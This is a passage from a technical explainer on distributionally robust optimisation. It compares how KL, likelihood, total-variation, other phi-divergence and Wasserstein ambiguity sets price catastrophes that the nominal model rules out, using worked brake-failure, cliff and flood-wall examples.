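It is hard to say what the floor should be. The car's owner could add one imaginary brake failure to her forty months of records, for an estimate of 2.4%, or a hundredth of a failure, for 0.025%. Neither number comes from the records, so in effect she would be choosing the probability of the catastrophe herself, and the KL ball would then protect her against errors in that estimate. This may work well if she has an outside basis for the number, such as national accident statistics.

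Shen and colleagues do something similar for power systems. They include extreme events in the reference distribution, then add a KL term to the Wasserstein distance to restrain the adversary. In their small example, the worst-case probability of the extreme event is 4.79% with a weight of 0.97 on the KL term, compared with 8.5% under Wasserstein alone. They also prove that any positive weight on the KL term confines the adversary to scenarios with positive reference probability, so an extreme event omitted from the reference distribution would keep zero probability even if the KL weight were tiny.

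### The case for KL anyway

Hu and Hong show that the KL dual reduces a worst-case problem over infinitely many distributions to an ordinary minimisation with one extra variable, which is often about as hard as the original non-robust problem. They also note that if losses have a heavy tail under the nominal model, meaning that very large losses do not become rare fast enough, the KL worst case is infinite at every positive radius. Disasters that the nominal model allows can therefore make the KL worst case infinite, even though every distribution in the ball gives zero probability to the disasters that the model rules out.

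The deeper defence is statistical and comes from the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent. In their construction, as *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) summarises it, the decision maker starts from a single approximating model and considers perturbations that the available sample can't easily distinguish from it. *Robust Estimation and Control Under Commitment* explains that these perturbations are measured by relative entropy, another name for the KL divergence, because models at a small relative entropy are statistically difficult to distinguish from the approximating one. The data would already have ruled out a model that was easy to distinguish, so there would be little point in planning against it.

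If $Q$ is the true model, $\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$ is the average evidence against $P$ per observation, measured as the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. For a car whose monthly chance of breaking down is 30% rather than the nominal 10%, this is about 0.154 per month, so it would take about twenty months on average to build up evidence of 20 to 1.

Anderson, Hansen and Sargent, in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, turn this into a rule for how much misspecification to guard against, given the length of the data record. The usual tool is the detection error probability, the chance that a statistician picks the wrong model after seeing a record from one of two models. The two are equally likely beforehand, and the statistician picks the one under which the record is more probable. The probability of error is 0.5 when the models are indistinguishable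 and approaches 0 when they are easy to tell apart. *Sovereign Default Risk and Uncertainty Premia* (2015), which has 74 observations, accepts alternative models with a detection error probability of at least 0.2.

This is a good argument for including the models in a KL ball, because a small KL divergence guarantees that two models are hard to tell apart. It is a poor argument for excluding all other models, since two models with a large divergence can still be hard to tell apart, and this matters most for catastrophes.

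Suppose the brake failure has a true chance of 1 in 1,000 per month, and the nominal model gives it zero but is otherwise right. The KL divergence is infinite because a single failure would refute the nominal model. Until a failure happens, each uneventful month counts very slightly in the nominal model's favour. The statistician errs only when brake failure is possible and none has occurred, so the detection error probability after forty months is ½ × 0.999⁴⁰, or about 0.48. That probability takes 916 months, more than 76 years, to fall below 0.2. By the economists' own test, the planner should fear this alternative, yet it lies outside every KL ball.

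A defender of KL could reply that diagnostics and better modelling should deal with large model errors, while robustness should insure against the small ones that are hard to detect. *Minimizing Sensitivity to Model Misspecification* (2018), which also sets the size of its neighbourhood by detection error, takes this position. It works when a large error shows up in the data before it does much harm. For example, a central bank with a poor model of inflation sees its forecasts miss and can revise the model. *3D-Learning* (2026) describes a harder case in machine learning, where absolute continuity limits robustness if a deployed system meets scenarios outside the support of its training distribution.

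In the brake example, the observation that would give failure a positive nominal probability is the failure itself. Through forty months without one, the owner's KL ball gives brake failure zero probability at any radius. If the brakes fail in month 41, her estimate rises to 1 in 41, and a radius of 0.25 now lets the adversary put about 19% on another failure, so the planner becomes very cautious about brakes only after they have failed.

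## Which other divergences can reach it, and how does total variation price it?

KL and total variation both belong to a family called φ-divergences. A φ-divergence takes the ratio $Q(x)/P(x)$ for each state, passes it through a convex function $\varphi$ with $\varphi(1)=0$, and averages the results under the nominal model:

$$D_\varphi(Q,P) = \sum_x P(x)\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\right).$$

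KL uses $\varphi(t) = t\ln t - t + 1$ and total variation uses $\varphi(t)=\tfrac12\lvert t-1\rvert$. How fast $\varphi$ grows determines whether the ambiguity set of a divergence in this family includes models that give positive probability to a catastrophe with zero nominal probability.

### The charge for leaving the support

The ratio is undefined where $P(x)=0$, so the formula needs a rule for those states. Take a state with a small nominal probability $p$ and let the adversary raise it to $q$. Its term is $p\,\varphi(q/p)$. With $t=q/p$, this equals $q\,\varphi(t)/t$. As $p$ shrinks with $q$ fixed, $t$ grows without limit and the term approaches $q$ times

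$$c = \lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{\varphi(t)}{t}.$$

This limit is the growth constant $c$. Under the standard definition, a state with zero nominal probability adds $cq$ to the divergence when the alternative model gives it probability $q$, so $c$ is the divergence added per unit of probability placed outside the nominal model's support. For total variation, $c$ is ½. For KL, $\varphi(t)/t = \ln t - 1 + 1/t$, which grows without bound as $t$ increases, so $c$ is infinite.

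The adversary must also take that probability from other states, which uses up radius too. Because $\varphi$ is convex, the smallest charge comes from scaling every supported state by the same factor $1-q$, which uses $\varphi(1-q)$. An adversary with radius $r$ can therefore put $q$ outside the support exactly when

$$c\,q + \varphi(1-q) \le r.$$

For total variation, the two parts are $q/2$ each, so they add up to $q$. A radius of 0.25 therefore allowed a probability of 0.25 on the fall, although one might expect 0.5 from the growth constant alone.

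The growth constants below come from a table by Kuhn and colleagues, except the one for Hellinger. The last two columns apply each divergence to the five-state cliff at a radius of 0.25.

| Divergence | $\varphi(t)$ | Growth constant | Most probability allowed off the support | At radius 0.25 | Worst-case value on the cliff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | $t\ln t - t + 1$ | infinite | 0 | 0 | −3.4 |
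| Pearson chi-squared | $(t-1)^2$ | infinite | 0 | 0 | 23.7 |
| Total variation | $\tfrac12\lvert t-1\rvert$ | ½ | $r$ | 0.250 | −217.5 |
| Hellinger | $(\sqrt t-1)^2$ | 1 | $r - r^2/4$ | 0.234 | −194.4 |
| Likelihood | $-\ln t + t - 1$ | 1 | $1-e^{-r}$ | 0.221 | −178.3 |
| Neyman chi-squared | $(t-1)^2/t$ | 1 | $r/(1+r)$ | 0.200 | −155.0 |

Whether the growth constant is finite matters, but its size is a poor basis for ranking divergences, because adding a multiple of $t-1$ to $\varphi$ changes the constant without changing the divergence between any two probability distributions. For example, the likelihood divergence can also be written with $\varphi(t)=-\ln t$, which has a growth constant of 0. In that form, only the states that lose probability add to the divergence.

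KL is a limiting case of the Cressie–Read divergences, whose parameter $\beta$ runs from 0 at the likelihood divergence to 1 at KL. Their growth constant, $1/(1-\beta)$, is finite for every $\beta$ below 1, so even a divergence very close to KL can reach the catastrophe. The most probability the adversary can put on the fall shrinks as $\beta$ rises. At a radius of 0.25, it is 22.1% near $\beta=0$, 12.1% at 0.5, 2.5% at 0.9 and 0.25% at 0.99.

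The growth constant also shows up in the dual problem. Kuhn and colleagues write the worst-case loss as a minimum over two numbers, a level $\lambda_0$ and a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$. Everything in the objective is either a constant or an average under the nominal model, so a state with zero nominal probability can only matter through the constraint

$$\lambda_0 + c\,\lambda \;\ge\; \max_x \ell(x),$$

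where $\ell(x)$ is the loss in state $x$ and the maximum runs over all states. If $c$ is infinite, the constraint holds automatically and the catastrophe has no effect.

### Popping and suppressing

Love and Bayraksan, in *Phi-Divergence Constrained Ambiguous Stochastic Programs*, classify divergences by whether they can "pop" or "suppress" scenarios. A divergence can pop a scenario that has zero nominal probability if its ball contains a distribution that gives the scenario positive probability, which requires a finite growth constant. It can suppress a scenario that the nominal model allows if its ball contains a distribution that gives the scenario zero probability, which requires $\varphi(0)$ to be finite.

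| | Can suppress | Cannot suppress |
|---|---|---|
| **Can pop** | Total variation, Hellinger | Likelihood, Neyman chi-squared |
| **Cannot pop** | KL, Pearson chi-squared | J-divergence (KL in both directions, added) |

Reversing the arguments of a divergence swaps the two abilities. KL can suppress but not pop, so the likelihood divergence can pop but not suppress. A symmetric divergence has both abilities or neither. (Love and Bayraksan call Neyman's version simply "χ²" and Pearson's "modified χ²", which is easy to misread.)

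Love and Bayraksan advise against suppression when the scenarios come from high-quality data, because an adversary should not be able to assign zero probability to a reliably observed scenario. They advise against popping when the scenarios come strictly from observation and the modeller has little theoretical understanding of the problem. But if every listed scenario has been observed at least once, none has zero nominal probability, so allowing popping makes no difference. Popping matters when the list also includes scenarios added by an expert, and they find it attractive in that case.

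They also prove that only the worst scenario can be popped, because the growth constant is the same for every unobserved scenario, which gives the adversary no reason to choose any other. If the cliff had a second unobserved disaster worth −900, the adversary would ignore it in favour of the fall at −1,000, and the second disaster's price would be zero. This gap is much milder than KL's, since the adversary would turn to the second disaster if the fall were removed from the set of scenarios. An unobserved scenario that is less bad than the worst observed one never pops.

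Love and Bayraksan test this on a small electricity problem. The planner first decides how much capacity to build for two generators, then runs them under uncertain demand and availability. They take six of the original problem's 1,280 possible scenarios and set each radius with a standard large-sample formula for a 95% confidence region.

| Divergence | Observations of the costliest scenario | Radius | Worst-case probability of that scenario | Worst-case cost |
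|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 1 | 0.9225 | 0.7208 | 30,921 |
| Likelihood | 1 | 0.9225 | 0.7751 | 30,714 |
| Likelihood | 0 | 1.107 | 0.6273 | 29,775 |

In all three rows, the other five scenarios have one observation each. Removing the only observation of the costliest scenario lowers its worst-case probability under the likelihood ball from 0.7751 to 0.6273 and reduces the cost by about 3%. The new probability is close to the maximum the likelihood ball allows for that scenario, $1-e^{-1.107}$, or about 0.669. Under a KL ball, the same deletion would lower the probability from 0.7208 to zero.

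The probabilities are high in large part because the sample is tiny. With five or six observations spread over six scenarios, a large-sample formula is poorly justified and the radius is very wide. The test demonstrates popping well, but 0.6273 doesn't indicate what a planner with a longer record would get.

### Reversing the arguments of KL

A likelihood ball contains every $Q$ with $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$ at most the radius. The nominal probabilities now weight the logarithms, so a state with zero nominal probability contributes nothing to the sum. When the adversary moves probability to such a state, the divergence increases only because other states lose probability.

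On the cliff, the worst case follows from the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. Let $m$ be the lowest value of any state, here −1,000, so that $V-m$ is each state's height above the catastrophe. The inequality says that for every $Q$ in the ball,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[V] - m \;\ge\; \sum_{x:\,P(x)>0} P(x)\,\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\,\big(V(x)-m\big) \;\ge\; e^{-\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)}\,G \;\ge\; e^{-r}G,$$

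where $G$ is the geometric mean of $V-m$ under the nominal model. For the cliff, $G$ is about 1,055, so at a radius of 0.25 the value cannot fall below −1,000 + 0.7788 × 1,055, or about −178. The adversary reaches this bound by making each supported state's probability proportional to $P(x)/(V(x)-m)$ and putting what is left on the fall. The resulting distribution is about (0.373, 0.274, 0.082, 0.051, 0.219).

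The probability of the fall is slightly below the maximum of 0.221 because the adversary uses some of its radius to shift the other states towards worse values. If the fall had to stay at zero probability, the worst case would be about −22, so allowing the fall lowers the worst case by about 156. If the fall is worth −10,000, the worst case drops to about −2,167.

At very small radii, the likelihood adversary puts no probability on the fall. Giving probability to a state that had none increases the divergence in proportion to the amount given, whereas slightly reweighting supported states increases it with the square of the change. Small reweightings therefore lower the expected value more when the radius is very small. In the cliff example, the adversary starts putting probability on the fall at a radius of about 0.0027, or about 0.00002 if the fall is worth −10,000. A finite growth constant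 guarantees that the ball contains distributions that reach the catastrophe, but the worst distribution in the ball need not be one of them. A total-variation adversary has no such threshold, because total variation is proportional to the probability moved, whether or not the state receiving it already had some.

The likelihood ball also has a good statistical justification. With $N$ independent observations, the ball of radius $r$ around the empirical distribution contains exactly the models that make the observed data at least $e^{-Nr}$ times as probable as the empirical distribution does. After the car's owner has seen forty months without brake failure, a model with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a likelihood divergence of only 0.001 from the empirical distribution, although its KL divergence is infinite.

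Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn make the general argument in *From Data to Decisions* (2017). Everything that occurred in the data must be possible under the true model, so the true model always has a finite likelihood divergence. Its KL divergence is often infinite, because the data may lack outcomes that are possible under the true model. They also study how often cost estimates are too low. A sample average can be too low about half the time, however much data there is. They prove that the worst-case cost over a likelihood ball is the least conservative estimate for which the chance of being too low falls exponentially with the sample size, at a rate of at least $r$. But if $r$ is fixed, the estimate stays cautious even as the sample grows.

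Papers use the name "KL" for both directions of the divergence, so the name doesn't show whether a planner can reach an unseen catastrophe. It can if the nominal probabilities weight the logarithms in the formula. *From Data to Decisions* calls its divergence "relative entropy", another name for KL, and calls the ordinary KL ball the "reverse" one. Papers also disagree about which divergence others have used. Love and Bayraksan write that Calafiore, Hu and Hong, and Wang and colleagues all use "KL" for the likelihood divergence. *From Data to Decisions* classifies all three as ordinary KL, while Kuhn and colleagues classify the first two as ordinary KL and the third as likelihood. Love and Bayraksan are mistaken about Hu and Hong, at least, because the ball in that paper requires absolute continuity.

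### The total-variation worst case

As on the cliff, a total-variation adversary removes $\varepsilon$ of probability from the best states, working downwards, and puts it all on the worst state anywhere, whether or not the nominal model allows that state. What remains of the nominal model is its worst fraction $1-\varepsilon$. As Kuhn and colleagues show for losses, the worst-case value is therefore

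$$\varepsilon \min_x V(x) + (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-\varepsilon}(V).$$

On the cliff, the worst three quarters of the nominal model average 43.3, and 0.25 × (−1,000) + 0.75 × 43.3 gives −217.5 again.

If the best state alone has nominal probability of at least $\varepsilon$, the formula simplifies further, and the value falls by $\varepsilon$ times the gap in value between the best and worst states. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) proves this for radii smaller than the lowest nominal probability. Read literally, that condition excludes any catastrophe with zero nominal probability, but the result holds without it. The radii in that paper, in Love and Bayraksan's tables, and in *ORVIT* (2025), a paper on robust reinforcement learning, must be halved to match the one used here.

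Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, prove an equivalent form of the dual used earlier to check the cliff figures. It maximises $\mathbb{E}_P[\min(V,\tau)] - \varepsilon(\tau-\min V)$ over $\tau$, with $\min V$ taken over all states. Each $\tau$ gives a lower bound on the average value under $Q$, because capping every value at $\tau$ can only lower that average. The capped values lie between $\min V$ and $\tau$, so moving $\varepsilon$ of probability lowers their average by at most $\varepsilon(\tau-\min V)$. Since $P$ gives the catastrophe zero probability, it affects the bound only through $\min V$, which is weighted by the radius $\varepsilon$.

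### A hidden condition in many definitions

Many papers on total variation use a smaller ball because they define the distance through the φ-divergence formula with the density ratio $dQ/dP$, which exists only if $Q$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $P$. Lu and colleagues point out that all the earlier work they know of on sample-efficient robust reinforcement learning with total variation did this, and so implicitly excluded every model with a wider support. Kuhn and colleagues report that most of the optimisation literature also studies the restricted ball, though usually as an explicit choice. One advantage is that, with a finite list of observed outcomes, the adversary's problem becomes a finite convex program over them.

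On the cliff, the restriction rules out the catastrophe completely. The worst-case value is −17.5 however bad the fall is, the same value found earlier for a total-variation adversary that cannot cause the fall. Around a deterministic transition, the restricted ball contains only the nominal model, as a KL ball does. Any other divergence can be restricted in the same way, and a restricted likelihood ball gives −22 on the cliff.

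The condition is easy to miss because papers often give both definitions. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) defines its φ-divergences through the density ratio but also writes the total-variation set as half the sum of absolute differences, which needs no ratio and allows new support. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) is more explicit, relying on a separate definition of "support inclusion". *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) treats balls based on absolute differences separately from those based on φ-divergences, so the question doesn't arise for balls based on absolute differences.

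Lu and colleagues show that the duality result holds without absolute continuity and conclude that the earlier results extend directly to the full ball. In practice, the quickest check is to look at the dual that a planner computes. The planner accounts for the fall if the dual's minimum is taken over all states, but not if it is taken only over states with positive nominal probability. A program can also give the fall too much probability if it skips the zero-probability states when it adds up the divergence. It then counts only the probability that the adversary removes, which is half the correct total, so at a radius of 0.25 it would allow a probability of 0.5 on the fall and a worst case of −492.5.

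### What the radius means, and what it ignores

Kuhn and colleagues connect total variation to Huber's contamination model from robust statistics. In that model, a fraction $\varepsilon$ of observations comes from an arbitrary distribution $C$, and the rest come from the nominal model $P$. The mixture $(1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon C$ is within total-variation distance $\varepsilon$ of $P$, so the radius can be read as a bound on how often the nominal model may not apply.

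The worst contamination puts all of $C$ on the catastrophe. In the cliff example, this gives 0.75 × 57.5 − 0.25 × 1,000 = −206.9. The result is slightly milder than the total-variation figure because contamination scales down every state's nominal probability by the same factor, while a total-variation adversary takes probability only from the best states. Love and Bayraksan obtain the same mixture of the nominal average and the worst case with a φ that is zero when an outcome keeps at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of its nominal probability and infinite otherwise.

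Allowing an arbitrary $C$ is also the weakness of this approach. Total variation behaves like a Wasserstein distance in which every pair of different states is equally far apart, so a fall from the middle of a field is as easy to reach as one from the cliff edge. The penalty for the fall depends on its severity and the radius, but not on whether there is any plausible way for it to happen.

This can make the penalty useless for choosing between actions. In the worst-case formula, the term $\varepsilon \min V$ is the same for every action with the same radius. If the nominal model gives the catastrophe zero probability under all of these actions, the catastrophe's value cancels out of the comparison between them within that backup.

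Suppose the car's owner can drive next month or leave the car parked and spend 200 on buses. Under her nominal model, the car is certain to keep running either way, which is worth 1,000. Brake failure on a hill is worth −50,000. With a total-variation radius of 0.10 for both actions, each loses 0.10 × 51,000 = 5,100. Driving is then worth −4,100 and parking −4,300, so she drives. She would still drive if brake failure were worth −50 million, because both actions would still lose the same amount, even though a parked car is very unlikely to have its brakes fail on a hill.

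With a likelihood ball the cancellation is not exact, but the worse the catastrophe, the closer the ranking of the actions comes to their ranking by nominal average. A planner can correct this by hand. If the owner gives parking a radius of 0.02, its worst-case value rises to −220 and she leaves the car at home. She could also forbid the transition from a parked car to brake failure. Either way, she has to supply the judgement that one action is further from disaster than the other, because total variation contains no information about it.

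## What does a Wasserstein ball charge for a catastrophe, and what sets the charge?

A Wasserstein ball can account for how far an action is from disaster, because moving the same probability twice as far uses twice as much of the radius. To use this, the car's owner must list "running, on the road" and "running, parked" as separate next states. Suppose she puts brake failure at distance 1 from a car on the road and at distance 2 from a parked one, since someone has to drive a parked car before its brakes can fail on a hill. With a radius of 0.10, the adversary can move 0.10 of probability from the road to brake failure, but only 0.05 from the driveway. Driving is still worth −4,100, while parking is now worth 800 − 0.05 × 51,000 = −1,750, so she leaves the car at home.

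She would make the same choice whenever brake failure has a value below −3,000. She still judges which action is safer, but she now expresses that judgement through distances between states instead of a separate radius for each action.

### Replacing the limit with a fee

With finitely many states, the Wasserstein adversary solves a linear program. It chooses how much probability to move between each pair of states, so that the total of probability times distance is at most $\varepsilon$.

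The dual problem replaces the limit with a fee. Suppose the adversary may move as much probability as it likes but pays the planner $\lambda$ for each unit of probability times distance. It can then treat each nominal state $s$ separately, sending its probability wherever the sum of value and fee is lowest. In effect, the value of $s$ becomes

$$V_\lambda(s) = \min_{s'}\big[\,V(s') + \lambda\, d(s',s)\,\big].$$

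For any $Q$ in the ball, the fees add up to at most $\lambda\varepsilon$, so

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[V] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_P[V_\lambda] - \lambda\varepsilon .$$

The best of these bounds, over all fees, is the dual formula used earlier to check the cliff figures, and it equals the worst case. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, prove this under mild conditions for continuous as well as discrete nominal distributions. (An appendix by Ganguly and Křetínský prints a minus sign before the fee, which would pay the adversary to move probability further. Their main text has the correct sign.)

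The table shows the replaced values on the cliff for three fees. The last column subtracts $0.25\lambda$ from the average to give the bound.

| Fee $\lambda$ | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Average | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 100 | −175 | −450 | −725 | −92.5 | −367.5 |
| 1,400 | 100 | 50 | −300 | −650 | 5.0 | −345.0 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 50 | 0 | −500 | 42.5 | −457.5 |

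The optimal Lagrange multiplier, 1,400, is also the rate at which the worst-case value falls as the radius grows, so raising the radius from 0.25 to 0.26 lowers that value by another 14.

### From a single nominal state

Suppose the nominal model is certain of the next state, and a catastrophe lies at distance $D$ from it. Each unit of probability placed on the catastrophe uses $D$ of the radius, so the adversary can put at most $\varepsilon/D$ there (or 1, if the radius exceeds $D$). The value then falls by

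$$\frac{\varepsilon}{D} \times (\text{drop in value}) \;=\; \varepsilon \times (\text{drop in value per unit of distance}).$$

The next table applies this to four deterministic transitions on the cliff, each with a radius of 0.25.

| Certain next state | Distance to the fall | Most probability on the fall | Wasserstein worst case | TV worst case | KL worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | −175 | −175 | 100 |
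| 2 | 0.75 | 0.33 | −300 | −212.5 | 50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −500 | −250 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.00 | −1,000 | −400 | −200 |

The KL ball gives no protection in any row, as with every deterministic transition.

If the radius $\varepsilon$ is positive, so is $\varepsilon/D$ for any finite distance $D$, and the ball therefore includes models that give positive probability to each state at a finite distance. But Ganguly and Křetínský set the radius in proportion to the agent's uncertainty, so when the agent is certain, the radius is zero and the ball contains only the nominal model.

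A catastrophe within reach can still have no effect on the worst-case value, because the adversary moves probability to wherever the value drops most per unit of distance. From state 1, the stumble in state 4 lowers the value by 300 over a distance of 0.75, or 400 per unit. If the fall were worth −250, reaching it would lower the value by only 350 per unit. The adversary would then use its whole radius on the stumble, even though the fall is worse.

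A Wasserstein ball's ability to reach unobserved states also matters in problems without a catastrophe. Gao and Kleywegt consider a system that earns 1 for each arrival while it is switched on and costs 10 per unit of time to run. A planner who treats the recorded arrival times as exact switches the system on only at those instants, and earns nothing if future arrivals come slightly earlier or later. A KL ball would not help, since it can only reweight the recorded runs. A Wasserstein ball also includes distributions over runs with slightly different arrival times. In a small test with ten recorded runs, the robust plan kept the system on for intervals close to the best ones.

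### The order of the distance

So far the amount of radius used has been proportional to distance. The Wasserstein distance of order $p$ raises each distance to the power $p$ before averaging, then takes the $p$-th root of the total:

$$W_p(Q,P) = \Big(\min_{m}\sum_{x,y} m(x,y)\,d(x,y)^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

where $m$ ranges over the same transport plans as before. From a single nominal state, the adversary can put at most $(\varepsilon/D)^p$ on a catastrophe at distance $D$. With a radius of 0.1 and a distance of 1, that is 10% for order 1, 1% for order 2 and 0.1% for order 3.

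As the order grows, this limit shrinks to zero for any catastrophe further away than the radius. The infinite-order distance depends only on the furthest move. Its ball lets the adversary move any amount of probability up to a distance of $\varepsilon$ and none beyond that, so the rule that any positive radius reaches every state holds only for finite orders.

The order makes a large difference on the cliff, even with the same radius and ground metric. These figures use a radius of 0.25 and the original distances.

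| Order | Worst-case value | Probability on the fall | Price of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −345.0 | 0.40 | 275 |
| 2 | −146.7 | 0.21 | 128 |
| Infinite | −45.0 | 0.05 | 40 |

At infinite order, the adversary shifts every state's probability one step towards the edge, so only the 5% that was already next to the edge goes over. With a radius of 0.24, the adversary could not move any probability, because neighbouring states are 0.25 apart.

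A higher order therefore suits a planner who expects many small model errors and few large ones. If the planner mainly worries about a rare jump to a distant disaster, order 1 gives more protection at the same radius.

### The ground metric sets the price

Increasing the distance between neighbouring states on the cliff from 0.25 to 1 changed the Wasserstein worst case from −345 to −82.5. Total variation, the special case in which every pair of different states is 1 apart, gives −217.5, between those two values. Whether the Wasserstein ball gives a lower worst case than the TV ball of the same radius therefore depends on the units in which the designer measured the path.

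Multiplying every distance by four has the same effect as dividing the radius by four, so the designer can undo a change of units by adjusting the radius. Adjusting the radius can't undo a change in the relative distances, because that alters which states count as close to disaster. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot with a two-fingered gripper. An error in the predicted position of a block may be harmless in one direction, while an equal error in the perpendicular direction puts the block out of reach. Straight-line distance is the same for both errors, so the designer has to stretch the metric in the second direction.

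The metric also compares next states, so it cannot separate two actions that lead to the same one. In the bridge example of Ganguly and Křetínský, the agent can crawl instead of sprinting. Crawling costs 20 rather than 1 and reaches the goal whatever the type of opponent. The goal is at distance 1 from the fall, however the agent got there. If the agent's confidence that the opponent is benign is $\alpha$, and the radius is small enough that no probability runs out, the worst-case values are

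$$\text{sprint: } -1{,}001 + 1{,}100(\alpha-\varepsilon), \qquad \text{crawl: } 80 - 1{,}100\,\varepsilon .$$

The radius lowers the values of both actions by the same amount, so it cancels out of the comparison. The agent switches to sprinting at a confidence of 1,081/1,100 (about 98.3%). Ganguly and Křetínský note that this threshold does not depend on how strongly the radius responds to uncertainty. A planner with no ambiguity set would have the same threshold, so in this example the Wasserstein ball changes the actions' values without changing which action the agent chooses. If the model had separate states for a goal reached by sprinting and a goal reached by crawling, as in the car example, the designer could give the two actions different penalties.

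### When nearby errors are the likely ones

A ground metric makes sense when small displacements are more plausible than large ones. Gao and Kleywegt illustrate this with photographs, which they summarise by the share of pixels at each of 256 grey levels. A camera with poor contrast dulls the true image by making dark pixels lighter and light pixels darker. The dull image is the nominal model, which they compare with the true image and with a third image too dark to show much detail.

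| Distance from the nominal image | True image | Overly dark image |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 5.05 | 2.33 |
| Wasserstein, order 1 | 30.7 | 84.0 |

The dark image is closer to the nominal one in KL divergence than the true image is. Any KL ball that contains the true image therefore also contains the dark one, and a ball with a radius between 2.33 and 5.05 contains the dark image but not the true one. The divergence compares the two histograms one grey level at a time, so it ignores how far pixels shift, though most of the camera's errors are small shifts to nearby levels. The Wasserstein distance takes the size of these shifts into account. Pixels move an average of 30.7 levels to restore the true image and 84.0 to produce the dark one.

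The example favours Wasserstein because loss of contrast moves pixel values a short way. A camera with dead pixels would turn some bright pixels completely black, a long move that would be implausible under a Wasserstein ball.

Gao and Kleywegt's other comparison involves a shopkeeper who must choose how much to stock before knowing demand, which lies between 0 and 100. They compare the Wasserstein ball with the likelihood ball, which they call Burg entropy, and set each radius so that the ball contains the true distribution with at least 95% probability. When demand follows a binomial distribution centred on 50, the worst case in the likelihood ball has a large spike at 100, which is largest with only 50 observations. The worst case in the Wasserstein ball has one smooth hump at low demand and another at high demand.

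They regard the spike as unrealistic, partly because the modeller chose the upper limit of 100 arbitrarily. This objection is fair when demand of 100 is an extreme version of ordinary demand. It is weaker for brake failure, which can happen to a car that was running well the day before. If a catastrophe doesn't develop through nearby states, distance from the nominal state may be a poor guide to its likelihood.

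### Distance between states that have no geometry

The states of a car have no natural distance between them, unlike positions on a path. Gao and Kleywegt suggest an interpretation that needs no geometry, in which the distance between two outcomes depends on how likely an observer is to see one when the other is true. The owner's distances in the opening example follow a similar idea, since they count the events that must occur before the brakes fail. Gao and Kleywegt also note that many of their results still hold for asymmetric distances, which would suit a cliff that is easy to fall off and hard to climb.

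Zhu and colleagues describe several distances used in reinforcement learning. For navigation, a designer might use the length of the shortest route between two places. For camera images, a neural network can turn each image into a list of features, and the metric is the distance between the lists. This learned metric is risky for unseen catastrophes, because a network trained on data without catastrophes has no reliable basis for placing them near or far.

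Another candidate is a bisimulation metric, which treats two states as close if they give similar rewards and lead to similar states under every action. It satisfies the equation

$$d(s,t) = \max_a\Big[(1-\gamma)\,|r(s,a)-r(t,a)| + \gamma\, W_1\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a),\,P(\cdot\mid t,a)\big)\Big],$$

in which the Wasserstein distance on the right uses $d$ itself as its ground metric. Zhu and colleagues explain that the optimal values of two states then differ by at most $d(s,t)/(1-\gamma)$.

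That property is useful for grouping similar states, but it makes the metric less suitable for accounting for catastrophes. It limits the drop in value per unit of distance to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so when the next-state values come from the nominal model, a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ can lower the expected value by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a radius of 0.1, the limit is 1, however bad the catastrophe is. This is because a worse catastrophe is further away under the metric, so the adversary can put less probability on it. A metric meant to account for catastrophes should measure how large a modelling error would have to be to produce the outcome, and the value function should measure the harm.

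### Infinite distances and infinite losses

If a catastrophe is infinitely far from every supported state in the ground metric, a Wasserstein ball of any finite radius gives it zero probability. It then adds nothing to the worst-case expected loss, as under KL. A designer may want this for a transition that really is impossible, but it can also happen by accident. Suppose the distance between two states is the smallest number of steps between them in a simulator. If the simulator has no transitions into brake failure, that distance is infinite, and the Wasserstein ball rules out brake failure just as the nominal model does. The ground metric must therefore be based on something other than the transitions that the planner doubts.

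The worst-case expected loss can instead be infinite when states can be arbitrarily far apart. Suppose flood damage equals the square of the water level, and the nominal level is zero. With order 1 and radius $\varepsilon$, the adversary can put probability $\varepsilon/x$ on a flood of height $x$, for an expected damage of $(\varepsilon/x)\times x^2 = \varepsilon x$. This grows without limit as $x$ does, so the worst case is infinite at every positive radius. Gao and Kleywegt prove that this happens whenever the loss grows faster than the distance raised to the power $p$, where $p$ is the order. They recommend an order high enough to prevent it. With order 2, the worst expected damage in the flood example is $\varepsilon^2$.

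A finite worst case can also be useless for making decisions. In one of Gao and Kleywegt's examples, the loss is the amount by which a quantity exceeds a threshold, which could be a water level and the height of a flood wall. If the nominal level is zero and the order is 1, the worst-case expected overflow is $\varepsilon$ for every wall, because the adversary can put ever smaller probabilities on ever higher floods. A planner using this ball would see no benefit in a higher wall. With order 2, the worst-case expected overflow for a wall of height $a$ is $\varepsilon^2/(4a)$ if the radius is at most $2a$, so doubling the height halves it.

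The flood wall follows a general pattern. If the loss never rises by more than $L$ per unit of distance, an order-1 ball of radius $\varepsilon$ can raise the expected loss by at most $L\varepsilon$. Huang, Li and Mao (2026) show in *When Wasserstein DRO Reduces Exactly* when such bounds are exact. For expected loss and order 1, the bound is exact if the loss keeps rising at its steepest rate, on average, however far one goes in some direction. The penalty is then the same for every nominal distribution, and it cancels when comparing actions with the same radius and steepest rate. Total variation had the same weakness in the car example.

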